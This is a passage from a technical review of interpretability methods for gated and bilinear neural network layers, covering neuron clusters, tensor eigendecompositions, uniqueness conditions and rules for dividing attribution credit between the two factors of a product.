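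They also silenced the subunits in an image-captioning model that supported a chosen object, such as a cake. In the best setting, this removed the object from 69 percent of captions and kept 56 percent of the other objects. The best sparse autoencoder setting removed the object from 53 percent of captions and kept 60 percent of the others. The product of the two rates was higher for the subunits, but neither intervention was very selective.

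The three language model examples come from one layer of Gemma 3 270M. The score in the table measures how well a single description of the whole entry predicts which new texts will activate that entry, with a maximum of 1.

| Output entry | Texts that activate it | Score | Subunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | web styling, conversational prose | 0.64 | 24 |
| 331 | chemistry, biology, software | 0.79 | 19 |
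| 543 | mathematical notation, everyday prose | 0.93 | 24 |

The subunits had narrower themes, including music releases, cell biology and sports scores. Bağcı and colleagues described only the 18 of 67 subunits that their evaluation happened to sample. Entry 543 scored 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematics and ordinary prose, so a high score for one description doesn't show that a unit has one meaning.

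The number of subunits depends partly on the minimum group size the researchers set, so it shouldn't be read as a number of concepts. The algorithm determines how many groups to make given that minimum. The researchers selected the version whose total number of subunits was closest to about 25 times the number of original entries, so that they could compare it with sparse autoencoders of similar size. On language models, the subunits performed well less consistently than on images, and some learned features scored higher on several measures.

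These results provide little evidence about whether an individual gated neuron needs splitting. Each DUNE subunit in Gemma is a weighted group of gated neurons, so it is smaller than an output entry but larger than a neuron. An output entry is also a less natural unit than a gated neuron, because it is a coordinate of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

### Clusters within one neuron

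Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar clusters in gated neurons themselves. They prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", and the model predicted "red". Three sign-split neurons in layer 22, all on their positive side, responded to the Russian word.

| Neuron | Other texts that activate it | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | various colours, the word "color" | 8.00 |
| 5039 | "red", "transparent", "display", "visibility", "redirect" | 5.31 |
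| 10102 | "red", "ted", "teddy" | 1.40 |

None of the three neurons represents only "red", but neurons 7405 and 5039 together write a direction that supports the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this by removing them. "Red" belongs both to the colours and to the odd mixture that activates neuron 5039, so each neuron narrows down the other's meaning.

A transcoder trained on the same model had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated each feature's output direction with a combination of four neurons. For one feature, neuron 5039 had a weight of 0.68, neuron 7405 had a weight of 0.38, and the other two had small weights. This combination had a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's output direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the other feature, combining four neurons raised the cosine from 0.58 to 0.78.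 The two features covered the "red" examples among neuron 5039's strongest activations, and other features covered groups such as transparency and fairness. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence from this one prompt as weak.

They also ran a broader test on 50 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. They sorted each neuron's activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active at the same time. They then gave a language model ten texts from each of two clusters and had it classify a new text into one of the two. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a harder version, the model had to match clusters to groups of four related neurons, based on the texts that activate those neurons, and it was right 76 percent of the time. This suggests that a few other neurons are often enough to indicate which of its meanings a neuron has in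 a given text.

A judge can tell these clusters apart, but the researchers fixed their number at 16, and some of a neuron's activations fit no recognisable theme. Transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski designed to divide neurons into clusters did no better than this simple sorting, and did worse in the harder test, at 60 and 66 percent.

### Two signs and many clusters

A gated neuron can therefore need more than one description for two separate reasons. One is that gating lets the neuron subtract its down vector as well as add it, so each sign of the activation can need its own description.

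Clusters have a different source, usually thought to be superposition. In neuron 5039, "red" and "transparent" both produce positive activations, so splitting by sign doesn't separate them. This kind of mixing doesn't require a gate, since it can also occur in an ordinary ReLU neuron, whose output is never negative. The number of clusters depends on how finely the researcher divides the activations.

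The two splits also allow different interventions. A researcher can silence the negative side of a neuron by setting its negative activations to zero, without checking any other part of the model. The "red" cluster of neuron 5039 can't be silenced this way, because the neuron writes the same down vector for "red" as for "transparent", and the researcher can't tell from its activation alone which of them caused it. To silence only "red", the researcher would have to check whether other neurons, such as the colour neuron 7405, are active too. The sign split therefore defines a unit smaller than a neuron, while a cluster depends on a combination of neurons, which is a larger unit.

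## Bilinear layers analysed as tensors

Researchers can use the weights of a bilinear layer alone to calculate how its neurons combine, whereas they run the model on many texts to find which neurons act together in a SwiGLU layer. However, deployed language models rarely use bilinear layers.

### Pairs of concepts

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed building models with bilinear layers because they are easier to analyse mathematically. Suppose a layer's input is 2*p* + 3*q*, where *p* and *q* are directions that stand for two concepts. A bilinear neuron's activation is then

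4(*g·p*)(*u·p*) + 6[(*g·p*)(*u·q*) + (*g·q*)(*u·p*)] + 9(*g·q*)(*u·q*).

The first and last terms are the effects of each concept alone, and the middle term is the effect of the pair. A third concept would add one term for itself and two for its pairs with the others, without changing these three. In a ReLU neuron, a third concept can make the sum negative and erase the effects of the other two, so the effect of a pair depends on everything else in the input.

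Sharkey hoped this property would help if models store far more concepts than anyone could list. Researchers might instead understand the smaller set of parts from which a layer builds its concepts, as a programmer can understand a program from its code without seeing every possible run. Sharkey presents this idea as speculative and reports no experiments.

### Building the tensor

A third-order tensor is an array of numbers with three indices, whereas a matrix has two. In a bilinear layer's tensor, one index identifies the output entry and the other two identify a pair of input entries. The tensor is therefore a stack of interaction matrices, one for each output entry. Pearce and colleagues' method has four steps.

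1. Choose an output direction *v*.
2. Add up the matrices in the stack, weighting each by the matching entry of *v*. The result is the interaction matrix for *v*.
3. Average this matrix with its transpose, which swaps its rows and columns. This removes the antisymmetric part, which never affects the output.
4. Find the eigenvectors *eᵢ* and eigenvalues *λᵢ* of the averaged matrix.

The output is then a weighted sum of squared projections:

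output along *v* = Σᵢ *λᵢ* (*eᵢ·x*)².

The same formula describes a single bilinear neuron, whose matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, while the matrix for an output direction can have as many as there are inputs. A small example is a layer with two neurons, two inputs and two outputs.

| Neuron | Gate vector | Up vector | Down vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | *x₁*(*x₁* + *x₂*) |
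| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | *x₂*(*x₁* + *x₂*) |

The first output is the sum of the two activations, (*x₁* + *x₂*)². Every entry of its interaction matrix is 1, and the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (0.71, 0.71). Neither neuron has this eigenvector. Neuron A has eigenvectors (0.92, 0.38), with eigenvalue 1.21, and (0.38, −0.92), with eigenvalue −0.21. Neuron B has the same pair with the two inputs exchanged. At the input (3, −2), the activations are 3 and −2, which partly cancel and sum to 1. Using the output's eigenvector, the same result is a single term, the eigenvalue 2 times the input's squared projection onto the eigenvector, 0.5.

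The second output is neuron A minus neuron B, and its matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The off-diagonal entries, 1 and −1, contribute *x₁x₂* − *x₂x₁*, which is always zero, so the output equals *x₁*² − *x₂*². Averaging the matrix with its transpose removes these entries and leaves a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and eigenvalues 1 and −1.

The same two neurons therefore produce different eigenvectors for different outputs. An eigenvector is a larger unit than a neuron because its term can draw on every neuron in the layer, and it is specific to one output direction. A researcher can still intervene on it by calculating *λᵢ*(*eᵢ·x*)² and subtracting that amount from the output along *v*. Erasing the direction *eᵢ* from the layer's input would be less precise, because other outputs may also depend on that direction.

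### Eigenvectors of digits

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each classifier had one bilinear layer. They took the output directions from the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the network's internal vector into one score per digit.

For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5 in different positions, and the next two matched its lower part. Those with negative eigenvalues matched signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where the stroke should be. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit barely changed the accuracy.

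When the researchers trained models of the same size several times, the top eigenvectors from different runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This is a harder test than retraining a sparse autoencoder on a fixed model, because the model itself changes. But the task made agreement easier, because all the classifiers had the same input pixels and the same ten outputs. Separately trained language models have no common coordinates for their residual streams.

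The eigenvectors also affected the classifier's output. Pearce and colleagues used an eigenvector for the digit 3 to calculate a faint pattern that could be added to any image. Adding it lowered accuracy more, and made the classifier answer "3" more often, than adding randomly shuffled versions of the pattern did. Without random noise in the training images, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge that are almost always blank, a sign of overfitting. The clean, digit-like eigenvectors therefore depend partly on the training method.

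Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the method could recover a known rule. They took the task from a public interpretability challenge, whose classifier answers "true" if an image closely resembles one particular "1" or that image's negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task and analysed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the hidden "1". Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to solve the challenge. However, the rule suits the method unusually well, because a squared projection is large for both a pattern and its negative. The method also couldn't be applied to the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

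Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, used interaction matrices to locate a hidden change in a model. They trained a bilinear classifier on photographed house numbers, then taught it a backdoor so that it classified any image with a small black diamond as a 9. They compared saved versions of the model from before and after the change, scoring each method by the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between periods. Comparing the model's answers on normal images gave 0.09, comparing whole tensors gave 0.24, and comparing only the interaction matrices for the digit 9 gave 0.43. The last comparison also identifies the affected output without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

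### Negation in a small language model

The language experiments used three bilinear transformers. The smallest had 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The other two had 162 and 335 million parameters and were trained on web text. In a deep model, the unembedding doesn't provide suitable output directions for the middle layers, so Pearce and colleagues took those directions from sparse autoencoders.

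One learned feature in the TinyStories model is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. The layer's input features for negation interact strongly with those for negative sentiment, but each kind has almost no effect alone. The layer thus reverses the expected sentiment after a negation.

The interaction matrix had two outstanding eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone projects about equally onto both eigenvectors, so the two terms cancel. When negation is also present, the positive term is larger. If *r* and *s* are the projections onto the two eigenvectors, their combined output is

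0.62*r*² − 0.66*s*² ≈ (0.79*r* + 0.81*s*)(0.79*r* − 0.81*s*).

This is the formula for one bilinear neuron whose gate and up vectors are almost perpendicular. Since neither concept has much effect alone, one factor must mainly measure sentiment and the other negation. The two eigenvectors therefore describe a single multiplication, which the layer may spread over many neurons. The factors are easier to name than the eigenvectors because each eigenvector mixes the two concepts.

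Using only these two eigenvectors, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation on inputs where the feature was active. For large activations, the correlation was 0.76. A correlation of 0.66 means that a linear fit explains about 44 percent of the variance. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

A broader test covered learned features in all three models. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and with two, most features had correlations above 0.75. These figures again include only inputs where the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs. The approximation works best for large activations, so it is still unclear whether the same description fits weak ones, which the range test requires.

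### The choice of output direction

These results depend strongly on the quality of the output direction. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the last, and approximated every learned feature with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
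| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The reconstruction error hardly changed, while the average correlation more than tripled. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that the layer's computations were too complicated for two eigenvectors to describe. The eigenvectors follow exactly from the weights once the output direction is fixed, but a direction from a sparse autoencoder depends on data and training, and the method was meant to avoid that dependence. An eigenvector for a digit score therefore does better on the independence test than one for a learned feature.

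A researcher who takes a direction from the unembedding still has to decide whether to explain a word on its own or in contrast to similar words, and the two choices give different units. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper, analysed the word "swim" in a one-layer TinyStories model. Many of the eigenvectors they first found would have suited any verb. They then subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", and the new eigenvectors were more specific to "swim". One responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to rain, puddles and baths, which involve water but no swimming.

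Pearce and colleagues also offer a method that does not require choosing an output direction. It flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row per output entry and one column per pair of inputs, and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the matrix's size. On MNIST, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues judged the results no easier to interpret than the analysis by digit.

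### Perpendicular directions and mixed meanings

The eigenvectors for one output are always perpendicular, so they cannot all match meaningful directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose an output is the sum of the input's squared projections onto (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which each represent one concept. The eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. They point along the sum and the difference of the concept directions, so neither represents a single concept.

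Eigenvectors can fail to match concepts even when the concepts are perpendicular. If two perpendicular concepts have equal weights, any other perpendicular pair in the same plane fits the matrix equally well, so the decomposition cannot identify the meaningful pair. When the eigenvalues are almost equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the eigenvectors through a large angle. If concepts overlap as the superposition hypothesis assumes, an interaction matrix with many large eigenvalues is especially likely to have eigenvectors that mix them. Pearce and colleagues suggest replacing the eigenvectors with a learned dictionary for the tensor, whose entries would not have to be perpendicular.

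The workshop paper shows that mixing occurs even in simple cases. One eigenvector for the digit 1 has one slant of the digit in its positive part and another in its negative part. The projection is squared, so either slant raises the score. The top positive eigenvector for the same digit responds most strongly to three images of a 4. The researchers expect that a negative eigenvector, which matches a horizontal line in the middle of the image, cancels this response. Describing either eigenvector alone would therefore mislead, because the score for a 1 depends on both.

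In the "swim" analysis, the top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which a verb often follows, and to text about putting on clothes, where the next word might be "swimsuit". Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected eigenvectors to mix concepts like this more often in large language models, where any one input contains only a few of the many possible concepts. An eigenvector can then combine concepts that rarely occur together without making the model's predictions much worse.

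### More than one layer

In a network of several bilinear layers, one can treat each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before, and repeat this back to the input. Pearce and colleagues did this for a two-layer MNIST classifier of width 300. For the digit 6, the last layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. The first-layer eigenvectors derived from the positive one contained sharp strokes of a 6, and some of those derived from the negative one contained a vague 6-like shape. They suggest that the negative part rejects digits that only roughly resemble a 6.

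The method doesn't scale, because the number of first-layer eigenvectors multiplies with every layer. Two layers of width 300 give up to 90,000 for each digit, and six layers of width 512 would give about 18 quadrillion.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoided this growth by analysing the network as a whole. They trained a three-layer bilinear classifier on house numbers and looked for the directions between layers that mattered to the complete network. This analysis gave between 2 and 13 effective dimensions at the four connections they measured, compared with between 83 and 229 from singular value decomposition of each layer separately. Removing the roughly 70 percent of dimensions that it ranked as least important did not reduce accuracy.

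The first two layers were almost linear. About 90 percent of the size of their interaction matrices came from products of an input with a constant, which only pass along a weighted sum. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable images of digits. This would not work in a network that used multiplication heavily in every layer. Even so, the large difference between the two analyses means that a unit chosen by examining one layer alone may be far more complicated than the rest of the network requires.

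### When the neurons are unique

The interaction matrix for a single output direction gives little information about the neurons behind it, because many different sets of neurons can produce the same matrix. A matrix of rank two or more can be split into rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, and the eigenvectors give the split with perpendicular directions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write the full tensor, which covers all the outputs, as a sum of one rank-one term per neuron. Each entry of a term is the product of one number from the neuron's down vector, one from its gate vector and one from its up vector. A third-order tensor often has only one such split, so considering all the outputs together may identify the neurons.

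The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a condition for this in 1977. For a set of vectors, let *k* be the largest number such that any *k* of them are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If a layer has *R* neurons, and this number is *k_D* for the down vectors, *k_G* for the gate vectors and *k_U* for the up vectors, then the split is unique whenever

*k_D* + *k_G* + *k_U* ≥ 2*R* + 2.

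"Unique" here means unique up to reordering the neurons and rescaling each neuron's three vectors. For two neurons, the left side must reach 6, so their down vectors can't be parallel to each other, and neither can their gate vectors or their up vectors. Neurons A and B don't meet this condition because they have the same up vector. A different pair of neurons would give the same outputs, with one computing (*x₁* + *x₂*)² for the first output and the other computing (*x₁* − *x₂*)(*x₁* + *x₂*) for the second.

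Real layers are usually too wide to satisfy Kruskal's condition. The TinyStories transformer has 512 entries in its residual stream and 2,048 neurons per layer. None of the three numbers can exceed 512, so the left side is at most 1,536, while the right side is 4,098. The split may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Later theorems guarantee uniqueness for many more terms when the vectors are in general position, as randomly chosen ones almost always are.

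A more serious difficulty is that a layer's behaviour doesn't determine its full tensor. The gate and up vectors always receive the same input, so, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain, two layers compute the same function if their tensors have the same symmetric part. Suppose one neuron has the gate vector (1, 0) and the up vector (0, 1), and another has these swapped. If their down vectors aren't parallel, Kruskal's condition holds. But both neurons compute *x₁x₂*, so a single neuron whose down vector is the sum of theirs could replace both.

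The function of a narrow bilinear layer determines its neurons if all the gate and up vectors together are linearly independent and no two down vectors are parallel. It leaves open only each neuron's scaling, its place in the order and which of its input vectors is called the gate. Each neuron contributes to any two output directions in its own fixed ratio, so comparing the interaction matrices for those two directions reveals which input directions go with each ratio. However, linear independence allows at most half as many neurons as inputs, while most layers have several times more neurons than inputs.

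These arguments do not establish whether the neurons in bilinear layers of ordinary size are unique. If they are, their uniqueness favours the neuron on the independence test, as it does in SwiGLU layers, but would not make the neurons any easier to describe.

### The cost of removing the curve

Developers are unlikely to adopt bilinear layers if the layers make models much worse. In Shazeer's comparison, bilinear layers came close to SwiGLU and beat ordinary ReLU layers, but Sharkey noted that this was known only for models of about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU in six-layer TinyStories models. With the same amount of training data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, and SwiGLU needed about 6 percent less data to match the bilinear model. With the same training time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337 and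 1.336, because each step of the bilinear model ran faster.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and measured how long each took to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers were "basically the same". Also replacing attention with a multiplicative version, which makes almost the whole model a tensor, required about 4 percent more data. In smaller models, the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training code had been tuned for standard attention at that size.

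Making image models deeper doesn't seem to increase the accuracy lost by using bilinear layers. In Dooms and colleagues' experiments on images of house numbers, bilinear networks of one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks, with the smallest gap at four layers. Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only slightly at the sizes tested, but current language models are often hundreds of times larger than the largest in Riggs's comparison.

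### Reaching SwiGLU models

No fixed tensor reproduces a SwiGLU layer, but Pearce and colleagues found a way to convert a trained SwiGLU model to bilinear layers without training it from scratch. They replaced Swish(*z*) with *z* × sigmoid(*βz*), which is the usual curve when *β* is 1 and a straight line when *β* is 0. They then gradually lowered *β* while training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million more tokens, compared with 3 trillion in its original training. Their result contradicts the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), which states that bilinear layers require training from scratch.

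The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training and an unchanged gate, and the gap was still shrinking. Conversion therefore seems to raise the loss only slightly, but the extra training may have changed the mechanism that an auditor wanted to study, so any finding would need to be checked in the original model.

One can also approximate a model's layers without changing the model. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the quadratic function that best matches an ordinary or gated layer when its inputs follow a normal distribution. The eigenvector method then applies to the approximation. For a one-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, the quadratic approximation explained over 95 percent of the output variance on artificial images with statistics like those of the real digits.

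For a SwiGLU layer without biases, the identity for *f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) implies that if *x* and −*x* are equally likely, the quadratic terms of the best approximation are exactly half those of the bilinear layer with the same weights. Only a linear term is left to approximate the effect of the gate closing. In an idealised case with a ReLU gate, where the gate and up sums are independent and normally distributed around zero, the approximation explains (1 + 2/π)/2, or about 82 percent, of the variance in a neuron's activation. Real inputs to a language model's layers may behave quite differently, and the figure for digits cannot be used to predict how well the approximation works on them.

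*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applies the algebra to a model's activations, which avoids the problem of the gate. Its dictionaries reconstruct the products of pairs of activation coordinates, and each dictionary entry is an interaction matrix with its own eigenvectors. In Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, one entry was positive for the word "for" in "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". Another distinguished "in" before a time from "in" before a place.

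Entries that combined several squared projections reconstructed the activations better than entries with only one. But these matrices are trained on data to describe the activations, so they don't show how the model's layers compute them. Dooms and colleagues had not yet tested the entries by removing them from the model. They also trained dictionaries that differed only in how strongly the training favoured sparse activity. Individual entries agreed 15 to 50 percent across these dictionaries, while the spaces spanned by whole dictionaries agreed more than 90 percent if the settings were similar. By the independence test, the shared space is therefore a better-supported unit than any single entry.

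## Dividing credit between the two factors of a product

A tensor analysis identifies which inputs a layer multiplies together. Tracing a particular output back through a model also requires deciding how much of that output to credit to each input. This is easy for a sum. If the output is 2 + 3, removing either number lowers the output by that number, so the credits add up to the output. A product has no such natural division, because setting either factor to zero makes the output zero, so each factor seems responsible for all of it.

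### One product, six divisions

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate value, Swish(*G*), is 2 and its up sum is 3, so its activation is 6. Common attribution rules divide the 6 as follows.

| Rule | Gate | Up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each factor in turn | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Share in proportion to size | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
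| Freeze the gate | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Gradient times input multiplies each factor by the rate at which the activation changes with it. That rate is the other factor, so the gate value, 2, and the up sum, 3, each get 2 × 3 = 6. The half rule halves both results. Freezing the gate means treating it as a constant, so the up sum gets all the credit.

Integrated gradients moves both factors from zero to their actual values and averages the gradients along the way. The gate's gradient rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the gate gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The up sum's gradient averages 1, so the up sum gets 3 × 1 = 3. Each factor gets 3 because the two move together. Arora and colleagues also describe a version for internal units that changes one unit's activation at a time. Applied to each factor separately, that version would give each factor 6, the same as removal.

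The last four rules in the table keep the total credit equal to the activation, a property called conservation. Without it, scores grow as they are propagated backward. Arora and colleagues prove that gradient times input gives twice the activation at a gated neuron if the sigmoid inside Swish is held constant. Doubling at each layer would make the credit for a path through ten gated layers 1,024 times too large.

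More than one rule conserves credit, but the proportional rule fails another requirement, that credit shouldn't depend on how the weights are scaled. Making the up vector 10 times as long and the down vector a tenth as long doesn't change what the neuron adds to the output, yet under the proportional rule it cuts the gate's share from 40 percent to about 6 percent. The half rule and the frozen gate give the same shares before and after.

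### Where the equal split comes from

The best argument for equal shares uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It adds the participants in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when added. If the gate value is added first, it contributes nothing, because the up sum is still zero, and the up sum then contributes 6. In the other order, the gate value contributes 6 and the up sum nothing, so each factor averages 3. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves the general case, in which each of *N* factors gets 1/*N* of the product.

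The proof assumes that an absent factor counts as zero. If we instead compare with a typical input, where the gate value is 1 and the up sum is 0, the up sum contributes 3 if it changes to its original value before the gate does and 6 if it changes after. Its average contribution is 4.5, and the gate's is 1.5. If the gate value in the comparison is 2, as in the original input, the gate gets no credit. Freezing the gate is therefore also a Shapley division, for a comparison in which only the up sum differs.

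The equal split also depends on what counts as a factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, repeated halving assigns credits of 6, 6 and 12 to 2, 3 and 4, respectively. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. In both networks, removing any one of the three factors lowers the output by 24.

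A SwiGLU neuron has the same ambiguity, because its activation is sigmoid(*G*) × *G* × *U*. Grouping the sigmoid with *G* gives the gate side 3 of the 6. Splitting the 6 equally among the three factors gives it 4, because two of them belong to the gate side. Multiplying *G* by *U* first gives it 4.5. Integrated gradients avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the function, not on how the factors are grouped. Applied to the gate and up sums, it gives them about 3.3 and 2.7 respectively.

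### Relevance patching step by step

Arora and colleagues apply the half rule in relevance patching (RelP), the five-step method they used to find their circuits of about 200 neurons.

1. Run the model on a text and store its activations. If the text has a counterpart, such as "The parent" for "The parents", run that too.
2. Freeze three quantities at their stored values: the sigmoid inside each Swish, the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream, and the attention weights, which set how much each token position draws from the others.
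3. Work backward from the behaviour score *m* to get its gradient with respect to every unit, halving the gradient wherever it passes through a product of gate and up.
4. Multiply each unit's activation by its gradient. With paired texts, use the difference between its two activations instead.
5. Keep the units with the highest scores and test them as a circuit in the original model, with nothing frozen.

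Freezing and halving change only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

For the neuron with activation 6, the gate sum is about 2.22 and its sigmoid about 0.90. The ordinary gradient credits the gate sum with 7.3, because raising it also raises the sigmoid, and credits the up sum with 6. Freezing the sigmoid changes the credits to 6 and 6, and halving them gives 3 and 3. Freezing the whole gate instead would leave the gate sum with no credit. Freezing the sigmoid also helps at the bottom of the dip in Swish, where the slope is zero. In the earlier example with a gate sum of −1.28 and an activation of −5.6, the ordinary gradient gives the gate sum no credit, while RelP gives it −2.8.

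Each attention head also computes a product when it multiplies its attention weights by vectors called values. RelP freezes the weights, which gives all the credit to the values, whereas it divides the credit for the gating product equally between the two factors.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares its scores with those from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one from another text. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for a method that uses ordinary gradients. But GPT-2's feed-forward layers have no gates, so this result doesn't test the half rule. RelP also did better in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which do have gates, but that comparison changed all the rules at once, so it doesn't show how much the half rule contributed.

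### How researchers chose between the rules

RelP's rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that start with an output score and divide it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Researchers first had to deal with gates when applying these methods to LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells multiply a signal by a sigmoid gate. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) gave all the credit to the signal. The gate's value still affects how much credit reaches the product, as the paper notes in defence of this rule, but whatever caused the gate to open gets none of that credit.

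Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, gave two further reasons for the signal-only rule. First, gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Second, the rule follows from finding the nearest point where the product is zero and crediting each factor according to the slopes there. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point. Changing the gate there has no effect on the product, so the signal gets all the credit.

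This argument fails for SwiGLU, whose gate value can be zero. In the example, the gate value of 2 is closer to zero than the up sum of 3, so by the same reasoning the gate would get all the credit for the product of 6. Rescaling the up vector to a tenth of its length would reduce the up sum to 0.3, and the up sum would then get all the credit instead.

In their experiments on ordinary LSTMs, the signal-only rule clearly outperformed the half rule. When they removed words from film reviews in order of credit, the half rule identified influential words hardly better than chance. They also trained 50 tiny networks to add two numbers hidden in a sequence. The credit for each number should rise and fall with the number itself. The correlation between the two was above 0.999 with the signal-only rule, but with the half rule it was 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second.

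Arras and colleagues also trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward in a task where an agent moves along a line collecting coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag pickup in memory, and that memory opened the gate of a coin counter. The signal-only rule credited the coins but not the moneybag, while the half rule credited both.

Later work moved towards equal shares. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) studied Mamba, a sequence model in which a gate multiplies the output of a memory component. They introduced the frozen sigmoid for Swish and found that splitting the credit equally worked better than freezing the gate. They didn't test freezing the memory component's output, because that component is meant to carry information over long distances. Achtibat and colleagues applied equal shares to attention,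 where earlier researchers had frozen the attention weights, and reported better results in Llama 2. In BERT, an older language model, You and colleagues then compared the same two methods and found that freezing the weights agreed better with the effect of removing each word.

| Test | Credit one factor | Split equally |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM gate, adding numbers (Arras and colleagues) | above 0.999 | 0.29 |
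| Mamba gate, film reviews (*MambaLRP*) | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| Llama 2 attention, Wikipedia (Achtibat and colleagues) | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| BERT attention, film reviews (You and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different scales. The first and last are correlations, and the other two measure how well the credit predicts the damage from removing parts of the input. The attention tests also changed how credit passes through softmax, the function that produces the weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the split. Which split does better can depend on the measure, even within one experiment. When You and colleagues also removed words from the same film reviews in order of credit, the equal split did slightly better, at 0.83 to 0.79.

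### Context or content

The signal-only rule treats the gate as context that sets the strength of a channel, and the up sum as the content that passes through it. The half rule treats both sums as content. Which view fits depends on the neuron. In the earlier "review" neuron, the gate detects that a verb is coming, which is easy to regard as context. But when a neuron's gate and up vectors both respond to the same concept, there is little reason to call one of them context.

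However, neither rule distinguishes these neurons. The half rule assigns 50 percent to each side and the signal-only rule assigns 100 percent to the up side, whatever the neuron or text. The researcher fixes the split before looking at the model, so an auditor who used the signal-only rule and concluded that a neuron's meaning lies in its up branch would only be repeating the rule's assumption.

A neuron's own score partly avoids this problem, because the activation comes after the product and doesn't need to be divided. But the score still depends on how the rule divides products in later layers. Suppose neuron A supplies the whole gate value of a later neuron, and neuron B supplies its whole up sum. The later neuron has an activation of 6, which it adds directly to the output. Neuron C adds 4 to the output by itself.

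| Neuron | Output lost if removed | Half rule | Gate frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the gate | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, through the up sum | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C, directly | 4 | 4 | 4 |

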